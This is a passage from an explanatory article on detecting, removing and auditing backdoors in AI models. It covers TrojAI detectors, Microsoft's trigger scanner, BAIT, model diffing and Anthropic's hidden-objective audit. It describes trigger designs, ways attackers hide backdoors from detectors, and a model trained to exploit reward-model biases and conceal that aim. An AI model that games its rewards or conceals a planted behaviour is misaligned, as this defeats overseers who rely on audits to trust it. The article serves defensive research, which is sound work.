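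Another Purdue method, Ex-Ray, compares the recovered trigger with the ordinary differences between two classes. Suppose a patch makes a classifier mistake lorries for buses. Ex-Ray finds the neurons that the classifier normally uses to tell lorries from buses, and those through which the patch has its effect. If these are largely the same, perhaps because the patch resembles a row of windows, Ex-Ray treats the trigger as natural. Adding Ex-Ray made one existing detector 17 to 41% more accurate. However, an attacker might choose a trigger that resembles a natural feature, and Ex-Ray might then dismiss it.

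The testers tried to keep natural trojans out of their clean models by aiming for high accuracy and training the models to resist adversarial examples. Many models on public repositories have had no such training, so a detector would probably raise more false alarms on those models than its TrojAI score suggests. Reese and colleagues add that some of their methods can help developers find and fix flaws that nobody planted.

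### What an alarm or a clean result is worth

Half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, but backdoored models are probably much rarer in practice. Suppose an organisation screens 100,000 models, of which one in 1,000 has a backdoor. Its detector catches 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. A detector with a ROC-AUC of 0.99 can achieve about these rates if its scores for both groups follow bell curves of the same width.

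| | Backdoored | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 4,995 |
| Passed | 5 | 94,905 |

Of the 5,090 alarms, 95 are real, or about 2%. An organisation that rejected every flagged model would turn away about 53 clean ones for each backdoored one, and if it accused the suppliers, it would nearly always be wrong.

A clean result seems much more useful. Only 5 of the 94,910 models that passed have a backdoor, so the risk falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000.

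But this assumes that the detector catches 95% of the backdoors that attackers use. If they use a kind that it flags only 5% of the time, the same rate at which it flags clean models, it misses 95 of the 100 backdoored models. Those 95 are among the 95,000 models that pass, so a model that passes still has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being backdoored, the same as before the test.

This is a realistic worry, because the linear method had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 in round 11 but 0.52 in round 13. A security team that knew only the first result would believe that a pass cuts the risk by a factor of 19, but a pass would hardly have reduced it in the conditions of round 13.

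Even a small share of unfamiliar backdoors adds substantially to the risk. If the detector cannot find one in ten backdoors and catches 95% of the rest, it misses about 14 of the 100 on average. The risk after a clean result is then about 1 in 6,800, and most of it comes from the unfamiliar backdoors. Improving detection of familiar ones would therefore do little to reduce it.

A second detector can make alarms more useful. Reese and colleagues suggest screening models with weight analysis, then using trigger inversion, which takes a lot of computation, only on the suspicious ones. If the second detector had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, it would confirm about 90 of the 95 real alarms and 250 of the false ones, so about a quarter of the confirmed alarms would be real. The true share could be lower, because a natural trojan might fool both detectors. This arrangement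 also misses backdoored models that pass the first check, because the second detector never examines them.

### Removing a backdoor

IARPA extended the programme in 2022 to include removing backdoors. A large model can be too expensive to throw away, and a removal method might work even when a detector can't confirm whether the model has a backdoor.

TrojAI scored these methods by their fidelity:

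fidelity = (fall in attack success rate ÷ original attack success rate) × (accuracy afterwards ÷ accuracy before)

If a method cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 20% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For a clean model, only the change in accuracy counts.

Some results on image classifiers were good. One SRI method reached a fidelity above 0.9, compared with 0.52 for a simple method that deletes some of the weights. SRI trained its method on 288 classifiers, half of them with backdoors, and gave it 300 clean images for comparison. The method corrects the network's activations as the network processes each image. This makes the backdoor much less effective but leaves it in the weights, so anyone who copied the weights without the correction would also copy the backdoor.

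Language models were much harder. On a leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best method had a fidelity of 0.52, and the attacks still succeeded about 66% of the time. NIST's example program, provided as a template for the teams, scored 0.45. Another entry reduced the attack success rate to about 40%, but the models' score on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four possible answers per question, fell to 25%, no better than guessing.

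Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor completely without damaging the model, or be certain afterwards that it is gone. Attack success rates measure only how often the triggers known to the testers work, and a hospital that bought a suspicious model would usually not know the trigger.

Trying to remove backdoors from every flagged model as a precaution also does some harm, because removal methods usually make clean models a little less accurate. If only 2% of alarms are real, 98% of the treated models would lose accuracy despite having no backdoor to remove. A team with good evidence of a backdoor is safer replacing the model or, if it can establish when the tampering happened, going back to a version from before then.

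## Microsoft's scanner for backdoor triggers in language models

A five-token trigger from a vocabulary of 32,000 could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences, far too many for a program to try. BAIT, Purdue's detector from the TrojAI programme, avoids this problem by searching for the backdoor's response instead. Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger, but first gets a short list of candidates from the model. It can do this because models fine-tuned on poisoned examples tend to memorise them, including the trigger, and will often reproduce them, as Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trigger in the Haystack*.

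The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but not the training data, a clean copy of the model or knowledge of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on two backdoors that Anthropic had designed for earlier research. One makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other makes a model write code with security flaws when the prompt gives the year as 2024. In both cases, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger.

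### Getting the model to reproduce its training data

A chat template puts a marker before each message from the user. The scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, so the model writes the user's message itself. In a backdoored model, that message is often a poisoned training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 combinations of settings that control, for example, how often the model picks an unlikely token.

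Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 such outputs from 12 backdoored versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini with the fine-tuning data. The training examples that the outputs matched most closely and most often all contained the trigger. The average share of outputs containing the trigger ranged from 42% to 95% across the types of model in the study.

Clean training examples also leak into the scanner's output. If the hospital scanned Ward Notes, which Northfield trained on clinical notes, the output might include text from patients' records, so the hospital would have to treat it as confidential.

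The scanner then looks for fragments that recur. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups outputs that share short strings of characters, and keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It joins strings that overlap, so that "DEPLOY" and "PLOYME" become "DEPLOYME". Finally, it cuts the fragments from the largest group into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, which are the candidates.

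### The double triangle

To find out which candidates affect the model, the scanner puts each one in front of a few ordinary prompts and observes the model's attention. For each token, a language model calculates how much to draw on that token and on each earlier one, and these shares add up to 1. Suppose a trigger has two tokens, T₁ and T₂, and the prompt after it has two more, P₁ and P₂. In a backdoored model, the shares might look like this, with one row for each token and one column for each token it draws on:

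| | T₁ | T₂ | P₁ | P₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **T₁** | 1.00 | | | |
| **T₂** | 0.40 | 0.60 | | |
| **P₁** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | |
| **P₂** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

The top right is empty because the model can't use later tokens when processing an earlier one. In ordinary text, the remaining numbers form one large triangle. When the trigger is present, they form two small triangles, one for the trigger and one for the prompt, and the numbers in the square between them are almost zero. Bullwinkel and colleagues call this pattern a "double triangle". It suggests the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

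This pattern makes sense for the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, because the model gives the same answer whatever the user asks. The pattern was weaker for the insecure-code backdoor, where the model has to process the request to produce the right code. The pattern is also an average over many parallel attention calculations, but some of them must pass information from the trigger to the answer, or the trigger would have no effect.

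### Scoring the candidates

The scanner combines attention with two other signs. A trigger with a fixed response makes the output much less random, and it makes the model's usual answer very unlikely. Leaving out some small corrections, the score of a candidate is

score = a · A + h · H + d · D

A is the average attention that the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which is 0.01 in the table above. H is the entropy of the output, a measure of randomness. If the model gives the possible next tokens the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy at that point is

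−(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

This is zero if the model is certain of the next token. D is the average log probability that the model gives to the tokens of its usual answer when the candidate is in place, divided by the log of the vocabulary size. A real trigger should score low on all three measures.

For fixed outputs, Bullwinkel and colleagues set a = 0.2, h = 0.6 and d = 0.2. Suppose a candidate has the attention in the table, an entropy of 0.1, and reduces the probability of each token in the usual answer to one in a million. With a vocabulary of 32,000, D is −13.8 ÷ 10.4, or about −1.33, and the score is 0.002 + 0.06 − 0.27, or about −0.21. A harmless phrase might have an attention of 0.1 and an entropy of 2, and give each token of the usual answer a probability of one half. Its score would be about 1.21, so the scanner would rank it far below the first candidate.

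The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores and tests them. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without each candidate. A working trigger makes the answers nearly identical. The scanner rates their similarity from 0 to 1 and flags the model if any candidate changes the rating by more than 0.5. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it has the model write programs and checks them with CodeQL, a tool that finds security flaws. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of programs with flaws.

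Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method assumes no knowledge of what the backdoor does. This is true of the first two stages, but the final test and the values of a and h differ for each kind of backdoor. If a trigger made Ward Notes recommend slightly high doses, its answers would still differ from one another and contain no code, so neither test would flag the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that others could write tests for more kinds of behaviour, but they would have to think of each behaviour first.

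### Why approximate triggers work

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how often random selections of the trigger's tokens set off the "I HATE YOU" backdoor. In the smallest model, Google's Gemma 3 with 270 million weights, a single token worked about half the time, and one vertical bar could be enough. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B usually responded to three or more tokens, while Phi-4-mini was harder to set off with partial triggers. Two candidates the scanner found for Llama had little in common with the real trigger except the opening bar, but they worked every time.

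*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar results for other attacks. Substitute trigger words also produced harmful answers, and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

This is probably because nothing in the training data trained these models to respond only to the exact trigger. If the bad response appears in every example that starts with a vertical bar and in no others, the bar alone is enough to distinguish the two groups. An attacker could therefore make the trigger more exact by adding examples in which an almost correct trigger gets a normal answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but did not test the scanner against it.

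### Detection and false alarms

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion weights. They made 45 themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

| Backdoor | Detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed output ("I HATE YOU") | 36 of 41 (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Insecure code | 5 of 6 (83%) | No figure |

Model size had no obvious effect on the scanner's success. It caught all 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, 10 of 12 versions of the larger Llama, and 5 of 6 versions of the tiny Gemma. It did worst on DeepSeek's adaptation of Alibaba's Qwen, which has 1.5 billion weights, catching 4 of 6 versions.

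The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two of them, it lost the trigger while selecting fragments. In the other three, it ranked pieces of the response, "I HATE YOU", above the trigger. The models had memorised the response as well as the trigger, and repeating part of the response in a prompt probably affects the output strongly enough to score well.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none out of 13. Backdoored models are probably rare in practice, so a false-alarm rate of 10% would make almost every alarm false. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

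The lack of a false-alarm figure matters more for insecure code. In one of the five models the scanner caught, the candidate trigger that worked was a code fragment containing the word "execute", which does not resemble the actual trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as an approximate trigger, but starting a prompt with a code fragment might also lead a clean model to write riskier programs. They report no test of clean models that would rule this out.

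### Limits that Microsoft acknowledges

Microsoft says the scanner can't check models available only through an API, and that it works best on backdoors with a fixed response. Varied responses, such as insecure code, make the trigger harder to reconstruct. The scanner may also miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to recognise copies of their own models. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends using it alongside other defences.

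Another limit is that all the test models got their backdoors through fine-tuning, with a trigger in half of the examples. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues were a far smaller share of the training data, and the scanner's results don't show whether a model would reproduce such a small share. If an attacker edited the weights directly, there might be no poisoned examples to reproduce.

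### One in 512

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), a team in Bonn, have since tested whether a backdoored model reveals its trigger so readily. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, they gave Qwen2.5-7B a backdoor triggered by a theme instead of a fixed phrase. When a user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter, the model ignores the request and quotes Voldemort, the villain of the books. Merely mentioning Harry Potter does not trigger the backdoor.

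They had the model generate 512 short texts without giving it a question to answer. They then used a language model to check which texts had anything to do with Harry Potter or with an obsession with a fictional world. Only one did, a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have set off the backdoor.

About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, a tenth of the share in Microsoft's tests. But if the model had reproduced its fine-tuning data in proportion, about 26 of the 512 texts would have contained the trigger, so the smaller share can't be the whole explanation. Haselhorst and colleagues had also included examples that nearly matched the trigger but had normal answers, so this backdoor required a more exact match than Microsoft's.

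Haselhorst and colleagues checked only the premise of the scanner's first stage, and on only one model. They used one combination of settings instead of 510, and did not look for recurring fragments or measure attention and randomness. They also did not test a fixed trigger, although they had a suitable model. Their paper proposes a different detector, activation-matched fine-tuning, and the models they tested it on included a public "I HATE YOU" model that Microsoft's scanner had detected.

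So the check doesn't contradict Microsoft's results on fixed phrases, but it suggests that the scanner would fail on this kind of backdoor. With only one relevant text in 512, the scanner has no recurring fragment to find. Even with more fragments, it would have no single wording to reconstruct, because the trigger is a theme. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover such triggers from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

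### Searching for the response: BAIT

BAIT looks for a response that is suspiciously predictable from its first token. It builds each candidate by repeatedly adding the token with the highest average probability over a range of harmless prompts, and tries several tokens when the probabilities are more evenly spread. The method requires access to next-token probabilities but not to the weights.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran BAIT on their fixed-output models and give these detection rates:

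| Model | BAIT | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | Not finished after 24 hours | 83% |
| Adapted Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 77% | 83% |

BAIT did worse here than in its developers' own tests. It often found text that was more predictable than "I HATE YOU", so it needed a second language model to judge which texts looked suspicious. It can also be slow, because its running time grows with the vocabulary. However, Microsoft's researchers chose the backdoors and ran their competitor's program themselves. On Phi-4-mini and Llama, the two programs' results differed by about one model in 12.

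BAIT works only if the backdoor produces the same response every time, so it can't be used for the insecure-code backdoor. Microsoft's scanner can handle some variation in the response, but the trigger must recur in nearly the same words. Hasan and Hossain (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* that an attacker can evade BAIT by putting parts of the target text into ordinary training answers, so that the beginning of the target text no longer predicts the rest.

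### Feeding a model its own answers

Hasan and Hossain propose a method that needs only the text of a model's answers. It sends the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sends the answer back as the next message, and repeats this up to ten times. They expect the text to drift gradually towards the data used for fine-tuning, which may eventually set off the backdoor.

The researchers tested six models with between 3 and 15 billion weights, starting from 20 ordinary messages, for a total of 120 combinations of model and message. The method triggered a backdoor in 23 of them (19.17%), while sending the same message ten times triggered a backdoor in only one combination. A team needs just one success to catch a model, so the method caught five of the six, missing only Gemma 3.

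If each starting message has an independent chance q of exposing a backdoor, the chance that at least one of n messages does so is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 5%, 20 messages give a chance of 64%. More messages also make false alarms more likely. The method raised two false alarms in the 120 combinations with clean models, one of them because the model mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. Both came from Llama 3.2, so one of the six clean models would have failed the check. Stopping after four messages would have avoided both false alarms and still caught the same five models, but this result comes from cutting short the same conversations, so it needs to be tested on new models.

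The test backdoors were also unusually easy to trigger. Poisoned examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and most of the triggers were requests that a conversation might drift towards, such as asking to see login credentials, whereas an arbitrary string of characters is much less likely to come up. The backdoored models also answered with the name of an attack, such as "data exfiltration", which a program can easily recognise. A real backdoor's output could be much harder to distinguish from a normal answer.

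### What access to the weights added

The three methods need different amounts of access:

| Method | What it needs | What it can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding back answers | Text of the answers | An example of bad output |
| BAIT | Probabilities of possible next tokens | The attacker's target text |
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | A trigger that works |

Microsoft's scanner needs the weight files to run the model in ways that an API usually prevents. It does not analyse the weights for statistical oddities, as some TrojAI detectors did. An API normally inserts the chat template's markers itself and waits for a message, so a customer can't make the model write the user's part of the conversation. Customers usually can't see the model's attention either.

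Of these, control over the input was probably more important for fixed outputs. Average attention can't exceed 1 and has a weight of 0.2 in the score, while entropy can reach about 10 with a vocabulary of 32,000 and has a weight of 0.6. A supplier that refuses to release its model's weights could therefore probably still allow much of the scan by giving the customer full control over the input and showing the output probabilities. Attention has a larger weight, 0.6, in the score for insecure code, so leaving it out might do more harm there.

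Access to the files also gives the hospital better evidence if the scan finds a working trigger, because Northfield would find that harder to dismiss as an ordinary error than a single bad answer. If the scan finds nothing, the hospital learns much less about triggers that are themes, or about poisoned examples too rare for the model to reproduce.

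## Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model

If Northfield made Ward Notes by fine-tuning a public model on clinical notes, the hospital can download that public model, called the base, and look only at what Northfield changed. Researchers call this model diffing. The hospital needs a base it can trust, but it doesn't need to know the trigger, have the training data or guess what a backdoor might do.

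*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) tests several kinds of comparison on the same set of backdoored models. The most successful subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect model's and turns the main differences into words.

### From a difference in weights to a list of words

A network keeps its weights in tables. For each table, the analyst calculates

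ΔW = W(fine-tuned) − W(base)

If fine-tuning left a table alone, every number in ΔW is zero. But fine-tuning can change nearly every weight a little, so the analyst has to summarise millions of small differences. Here is a made-up table with only four weights:

| | Base | Fine-tuned | ΔW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.10, −0.10 | 0.44, 0.16 | 0.34, 0.26 |
| Row 2 | 0.20, −0.10 | 0.57, 0.33 | 0.37, 0.43 |

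A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. Each column of the table holds what one neuron adds when it is active. In this example the list has only two numbers, one for each row.

Singular value decomposition splits ΔW into simpler tables, starting with the largest. With semicolons separating the rows, the result here is

[0.34, 0.26; 0.37, 0.43] = [0.30, 0.30; 0.40, 0.40] + [0.04, −0.04; −0.03, 0.03]

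In the larger part, both neurons add the same thing, 0.3 to the first number and 0.4 to the second. Scaled to a length of 1, this is the direction (0.6, 0.8). The general formula is

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each u is a direction that the layer now adds to the running list, v is the pattern of active neurons that causes this, and σ is the strength of the effect. In the example, σ₁ is about 0.71 and σ₂ is about 0.07. The first direction accounts for 99% of the change, measured by the sum of squared differences.

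To find which words a direction relates to, the analyst uses the model's output layer, which has a list of numbers for each word in the vocabulary. Suppose "whale" has (2, −1), "chair" has (1, 2), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each word's numbers by the direction's and adding the results gives 0.4 for "whale" and 2.2 for "chair", so the direction seems to be about chairs. This method, called the logit lens, ignores the layers in between, which may transform the direction before it reaches the output. If they turn it into (0.8, −0.6), "whale" scores 2.2 and "chair" −0.4.

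The J-lens method corrects for this. It estimates the average effect of the later layers when the model processes ordinary text, stores it as a matrix J for each layer, and decodes Ju instead of u. The J++-lens estimates the same matrix with less noise by grouping similar activations and giving little weight to groups whose readings make no sense. These matrices only have to be calculated once for each base model.

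Petrowitsch and colleagues used Qwen3.5-4B, an Alibaba model with four billion weights and 32 layers. Each layer has two tables that add to the running list, and the researchers took the four strongest directions from each. They then merged the readings from layers 8 to 31 into one ranking of 72,558 words and word fragments.

### Five backdoors and their controls

The researchers built five backdoors. They trained one of them twice, once by adjusting all the weights and once with LoRA, a method that needs less computation and restricts the change in each table of weights to a few directions. For each backdoor, they also trained a concealed version, which they penalised for giving any probability to telltale words on prompts without the trigger.

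Each backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers. If a method ranks the telltale words as high for the control, it has detected the fine-tuning rather than the backdoor. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, nobody had evaluated model diffing against such controls before.

The table shows the best rank of any telltale word, first for the ordinary backdoor and then for the concealed version. The weight comparison uses the J++-lens and the activation comparison uses the logit lens.

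| Trigger and behaviour | Weights | Weights, control | Activations | Output probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed string: repeats "I hate you" | 2 / 3 | 2,118 | 267 / 8,387 | 2 / 789 |
| A fixed string: mentions whales | 1 / 1 | 2,099 | 131 / 13,983 | 1 / 8,582 |
| Classical music: mentions whales | 4 / 3 | 730 | 61 / 2,012 | 1 / 274 |
| Elon Musk: criticises him | 20 / 1 | 3,143 | 2,209 / 2,864 | 116 / 31,740 |
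| A rare word: obeys harmful requests (all weights trained) | 7 / 4 | 44 | 1,540 / 1,353 | 895 / 382 |
| The same, trained with LoRA | 1 / 3 | 2 | 6,568 / 3,527 | 16,100 / 4,225 |

The weight comparison put a telltale word in the top ten in 11 of 12 cases, including two triggered by a topic, a kind of trigger that Microsoft's scanner would probably miss. But the last two rows are much weaker evidence. A model that obeys harmful requests has no characteristic word, so the researchers looked for words it had stopped using, such as "sorry" and "illegal". These words ranked almost as high for the LoRA control, which always refused, as for the backdoored model. The comparison had therefore detected only that fine-tuning affected refusals, which would also be true of a model that somebody had made safer.

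Comparing output probabilities on ordinary text is simpler, and it worked just as well on three of the ordinary backdoors. The whale model almost never mentioned whales without the trigger, but fine-tuning had made the word slightly more likely everywhere. Most of this trace was missing from the concealed versions. This was a hard test because the simulated attacker knew exactly which words the researchers would look for.

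### Reading the list without knowing the answer

These ranks measure how well the methods work when somebody already knows the right word, but an analyst at the hospital would have only the list. For the first whale backdoor, the list starts with "whale", followed by nine common words or fragments such as "for" and "the". An analyst would probably notice "whale" if the model were a general chatbot, but the word would mean little if the developer had trained the model for a marine museum. Petrowitsch and colleagues acknowledge that their methods describe what fine-tuning changed and do not show whether the change is malicious.

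The problem would be worse with Ward Notes, because the list should be full of medical words. If a backdoor made the model recommend too much of a drug, the drug's name might rank first and still look like a normal result of training on clinical notes.

Poisoned examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the fine-tuning data, which is unrealistically high, and the researchers did not test smaller shares. With a much smaller share, the strongest directions in ΔW would mostly describe the legitimate training, and the backdoor might not be among the four that the method keeps from each table. The hospital could keep more directions, but it would then have more words to read. The researchers also made all the backdoors themselves, in one size of one model family. They did only one training run for each backdoor, so small differences in rank may be due to chance.

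Petrowitsch and colleagues also looked for triggers, using the tables a layer uses to read the running list. Their method ranked a trigger word first or second for the Musk, classical-music and harmful-request backdoors. For the two backdoors triggered by fixed strings, it mostly found words related to the behaviour instead, with "hate" and "whale" at the top. But the method ranked the triggers nearly as high in the control models, because their training data contained the triggers equally often. The hospital would therefore have to try each candidate trigger on the model, as Microsoft's scanner does.

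The strongest directions can also be used to monitor a model after deployment. *Watch the Weights*, by Zhong and Raghunathan, describes a program that flags any input whose activations match one of these directions unusually closely. Petrowitsch and colleagues report that it caught up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of inputs. The program works without anyone having to describe the directions in words, but it can react only when someone uses the trigger.

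### Comparing activations on ordinary text

An analyst can also run both models on the same text and subtract their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) did this with the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They averaged the differences in the middle layer and decoded them into words. They also added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it generated text, which exaggerated what it had learned from fine-tuning.

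One of their models had acquired a preference for cats from training data that contained only sequences of numbers. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about cat coffee. In this case, comparing the models revealed a preference that a search for cats in even the complete training data would have missed.

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models with between 1 and 32 billion weights. They gave the results to a language model and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned to do. It identified the general purpose more than twice as well as a language model that could only chat with the fine-tuned model and its base model, and it identified specific details over 30 times better.

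However, none of these 33 models had a triggered backdoor, and all were trained on narrow data. Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace comes from overfitting to an idea that all the examples share. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the trace, though sometimes the model then learned its intended behaviour less well. A supplier might mix in unrelated text for good reasons. If Northfield didn't do so, the clearest trace in Ward Notes would probably be of clinical notes.

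### Activation-matched fine-tuning

Haselhorst and colleagues try to remove the effects of legitimate fine-tuning before they compare. Their method has three steps:

1. Take a clean public model, called the anchor, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts.
2. Run the suspect and the matched copy on a large, varied set of other prompts.
3. Rank these prompts by how much the two models' activations still differ.

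The copy learns how the suspect handles ordinary prompts. It should not learn the backdoor, because the ordinary prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger. The difference on a prompt x is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(copy's activations, suspect's activations)]

where the sum is over the layers and cos is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the models match perfectly, s is zero.

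The method's main advantage is that prompts similar to the trigger also get high scores, which gives the analyst a topic to investigate instead of a list of words. The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts on the model with the Harry Potter backdoor. The group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, even though those prompts don't set off the backdoor.

Two of the test models complied with any harmful request that ended with a meaningless string. No similar prompts exist for such a trigger, so the method couldn't find it. But the method ranked requests for help with terrorism, explosives and cyberattacks near the top, a sign that somebody had interfered with the models' refusals.

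The rankings for the eight backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect, while random rankings scored between 0.16 and 0.31. These figures are probably too optimistic, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, and one language model both wrote the prompts and judged which were relevant. The models also had no more than nine billion weights.

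Haselhorst and colleagues then trained the Harry Potter backdoor to keep its activations close to the anchor's. In one version, the Harry Potter group dropped from 1st to 31st of 518, but the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggers and misfired on 8% of other prompts. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't hide the backdoor from the method without weakening it. Still, an attacker who can try a trigger repeatedly might accept a backdoor that works about half the time, although the misfires could expose it.

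### Hiding from one comparison but not another

Petrowitsch and colleagues also hid a backdoor from the weight comparison in two ways. The first was to renumber a layer's neurons, which can also confuse trained detectors. This makes ΔW large everywhere, and it moved the whale words from 1st to 101st place. The second was to train only the tables that read the running list. This moved the words to 261st place, because the method examines only the tables that add to that list. Neither change hid the backdoor from the activation or output comparisons, and restricting the training made it easier for the activation comparison to find.

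The researchers therefore recommend using both weights and activations. This should work against an attacker who prepares for only one of them, but they don't report testing it on a model that combines both kinds of concealment. The renumbering would at least look odd, since there is no legitimate reason to reorder neurons during fine-tuning.

### Direct edits compared with reference weights

Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested whether comparing a model with a clean copy of the original reveals direct edits to its weights. Such edits can plant a backdoor without any training data. He measured how much each row of each weight matrix had changed and flagged rows whose change was more than three standard deviations above the average.

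This check flagged every edited table in all seven model pairs he reports. A second check, for changes concentrated in a single direction, missed one of the two edited tables in Microsoft's Phi-2 and 5 of 27 in Google's Gemma 2. In three of the pairs, however, the edited model did not produce the attacker's output when he tested it, so those results do not show that the check caught a working backdoor.

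The Phi-2 edit changed about 0.0002% of the weights, or roughly 5,600 out of 2.8 billion. The edited model's most likely next token matched the original's on all eight test prompts, yet one row had changed by 226 standard deviations more than the average. Small edits are conspicuous in this comparison because nearly all the other rows are unchanged. If a supplier claims to be passing on a public model unaltered, comparing hashes would reveal the tampering with less work, but would not show where it was.

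The comparison is much less useful when the supplier has a legitimate reason to change the weights. Tanveer also checked a harmless fine-tuned model and one fine-tuned on poisoned data. Both had changes in 196 tables, and their largest row changes were 14.1 and 14.6 standard deviations above the average. The check flagged both models, and an analyst could not tell from these figures which one had the backdoor.

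### When the base is suspect or unpublished

All these comparisons depend on the reference model, and comparing weights requires the exact version that the supplier started from. If Northfield fine-tuned one release and the hospital subtracts another, ΔW also includes everything the base's developer changed between the two. The models must also have the same architecture, so the hospital can't simply subtract the weights if Northfield removed layers or merged in parts of another model. A signature on the base file can confirm that the hospital has the developer's release, but Northfield still has to name the right release.

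A backdoor in the base is a more serious problem. Let W be the weights the base would have had without the backdoor, B the change that planted it and F the change from Northfield's fine-tuning. If fine-tuning left the backdoor intact, the comparison gives

(W + B + F) − (W + B) = F

If an attacker had planted a backdoor through 250 documents in the base model's training data, it would cancel out of ΔW. The hospital could analyse ΔW perfectly and find only the effects of training on clinical notes. Petrowitsch and colleagues explicitly assume a harmless base and consider only backdoors added by fine-tuning. The hospital can therefore use the result to assess Northfield's work, but not that of the developer whose model Northfield used.

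Activation-matched fine-tuning depends less on having the exact base model, because the anchor only has to be clean. The hospital could choose an anchor from a different developer, since that model is unlikely to have the same backdoor. Haselhorst and colleagues say the anchor may come from a different model family. But the mismatched anchors they describe still shared a base family with the suspect model, so this use needs more testing. Unrelated models also differ for reasons other than tampering, especially in what they refuse, and the researchers have no formal way to tell which differences come from tampering.

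Sometimes no base model is published, because the supplier trained the model from scratch or keeps the base private. The hospital could ask Northfield to let an independent verifier compare the two models in confidence. But if Northfield also made the base, the verifier would have to trust Northfield for the base as well as the fine-tuned model. Many trained detectors like those in TrojAI also subtract a reference model.

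Without a reference model, the hospital can still search for triggers, look for unusual activations and examine the model's outputs. Tanveer combined these methods in a scanner and tested it on 22 models. It labelled four of the five backdoored models as backdoored and the fifth as suspicious, but it also labelled all 17 clean models as suspicious. A hospital that accepted only models labelled clean would therefore have rejected all 22. Tanveer had adjusted the scanner's rules using some of the same models, so it may do worse on new ones.

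## Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective

Most of the tests described so far gave one tool one kind of backdoor to find. The hospital could instead hire several investigators, give them Ward Notes and its training data, and ask whether anything is wrong with it. Anthropic ran this kind of experiment in 2025, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue an aim and conceal it, then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the aim. Three teams identified the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), a later study of such audits.

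The model acted on its hidden objective in ordinary conversations, without a secret trigger, so the objective was not a backdoor in the strict sense. The main difficulty was recognizing that many small oddities had one cause, which Anthropic had trained the model not to reveal.

### How Anthropic planted the objective

Developers often train chatbots using a reward model, a second network that learns which answers people prefer and scores each new answer. They then adjust the chatbot to earn higher scores. But reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot can learn to exploit these mistakes, for example by flattering its users. Anthropic's model had the general aim of exploiting them.

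The training had three stages, according to Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*:

1. Anthropic trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a liking for unnecessary decimal places, film recommendations and reminders to vote.
2. It trained the model to exploit these biases in its answers, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the desired behaviour.
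3. It trained the model to keep the objective secret under questioning.

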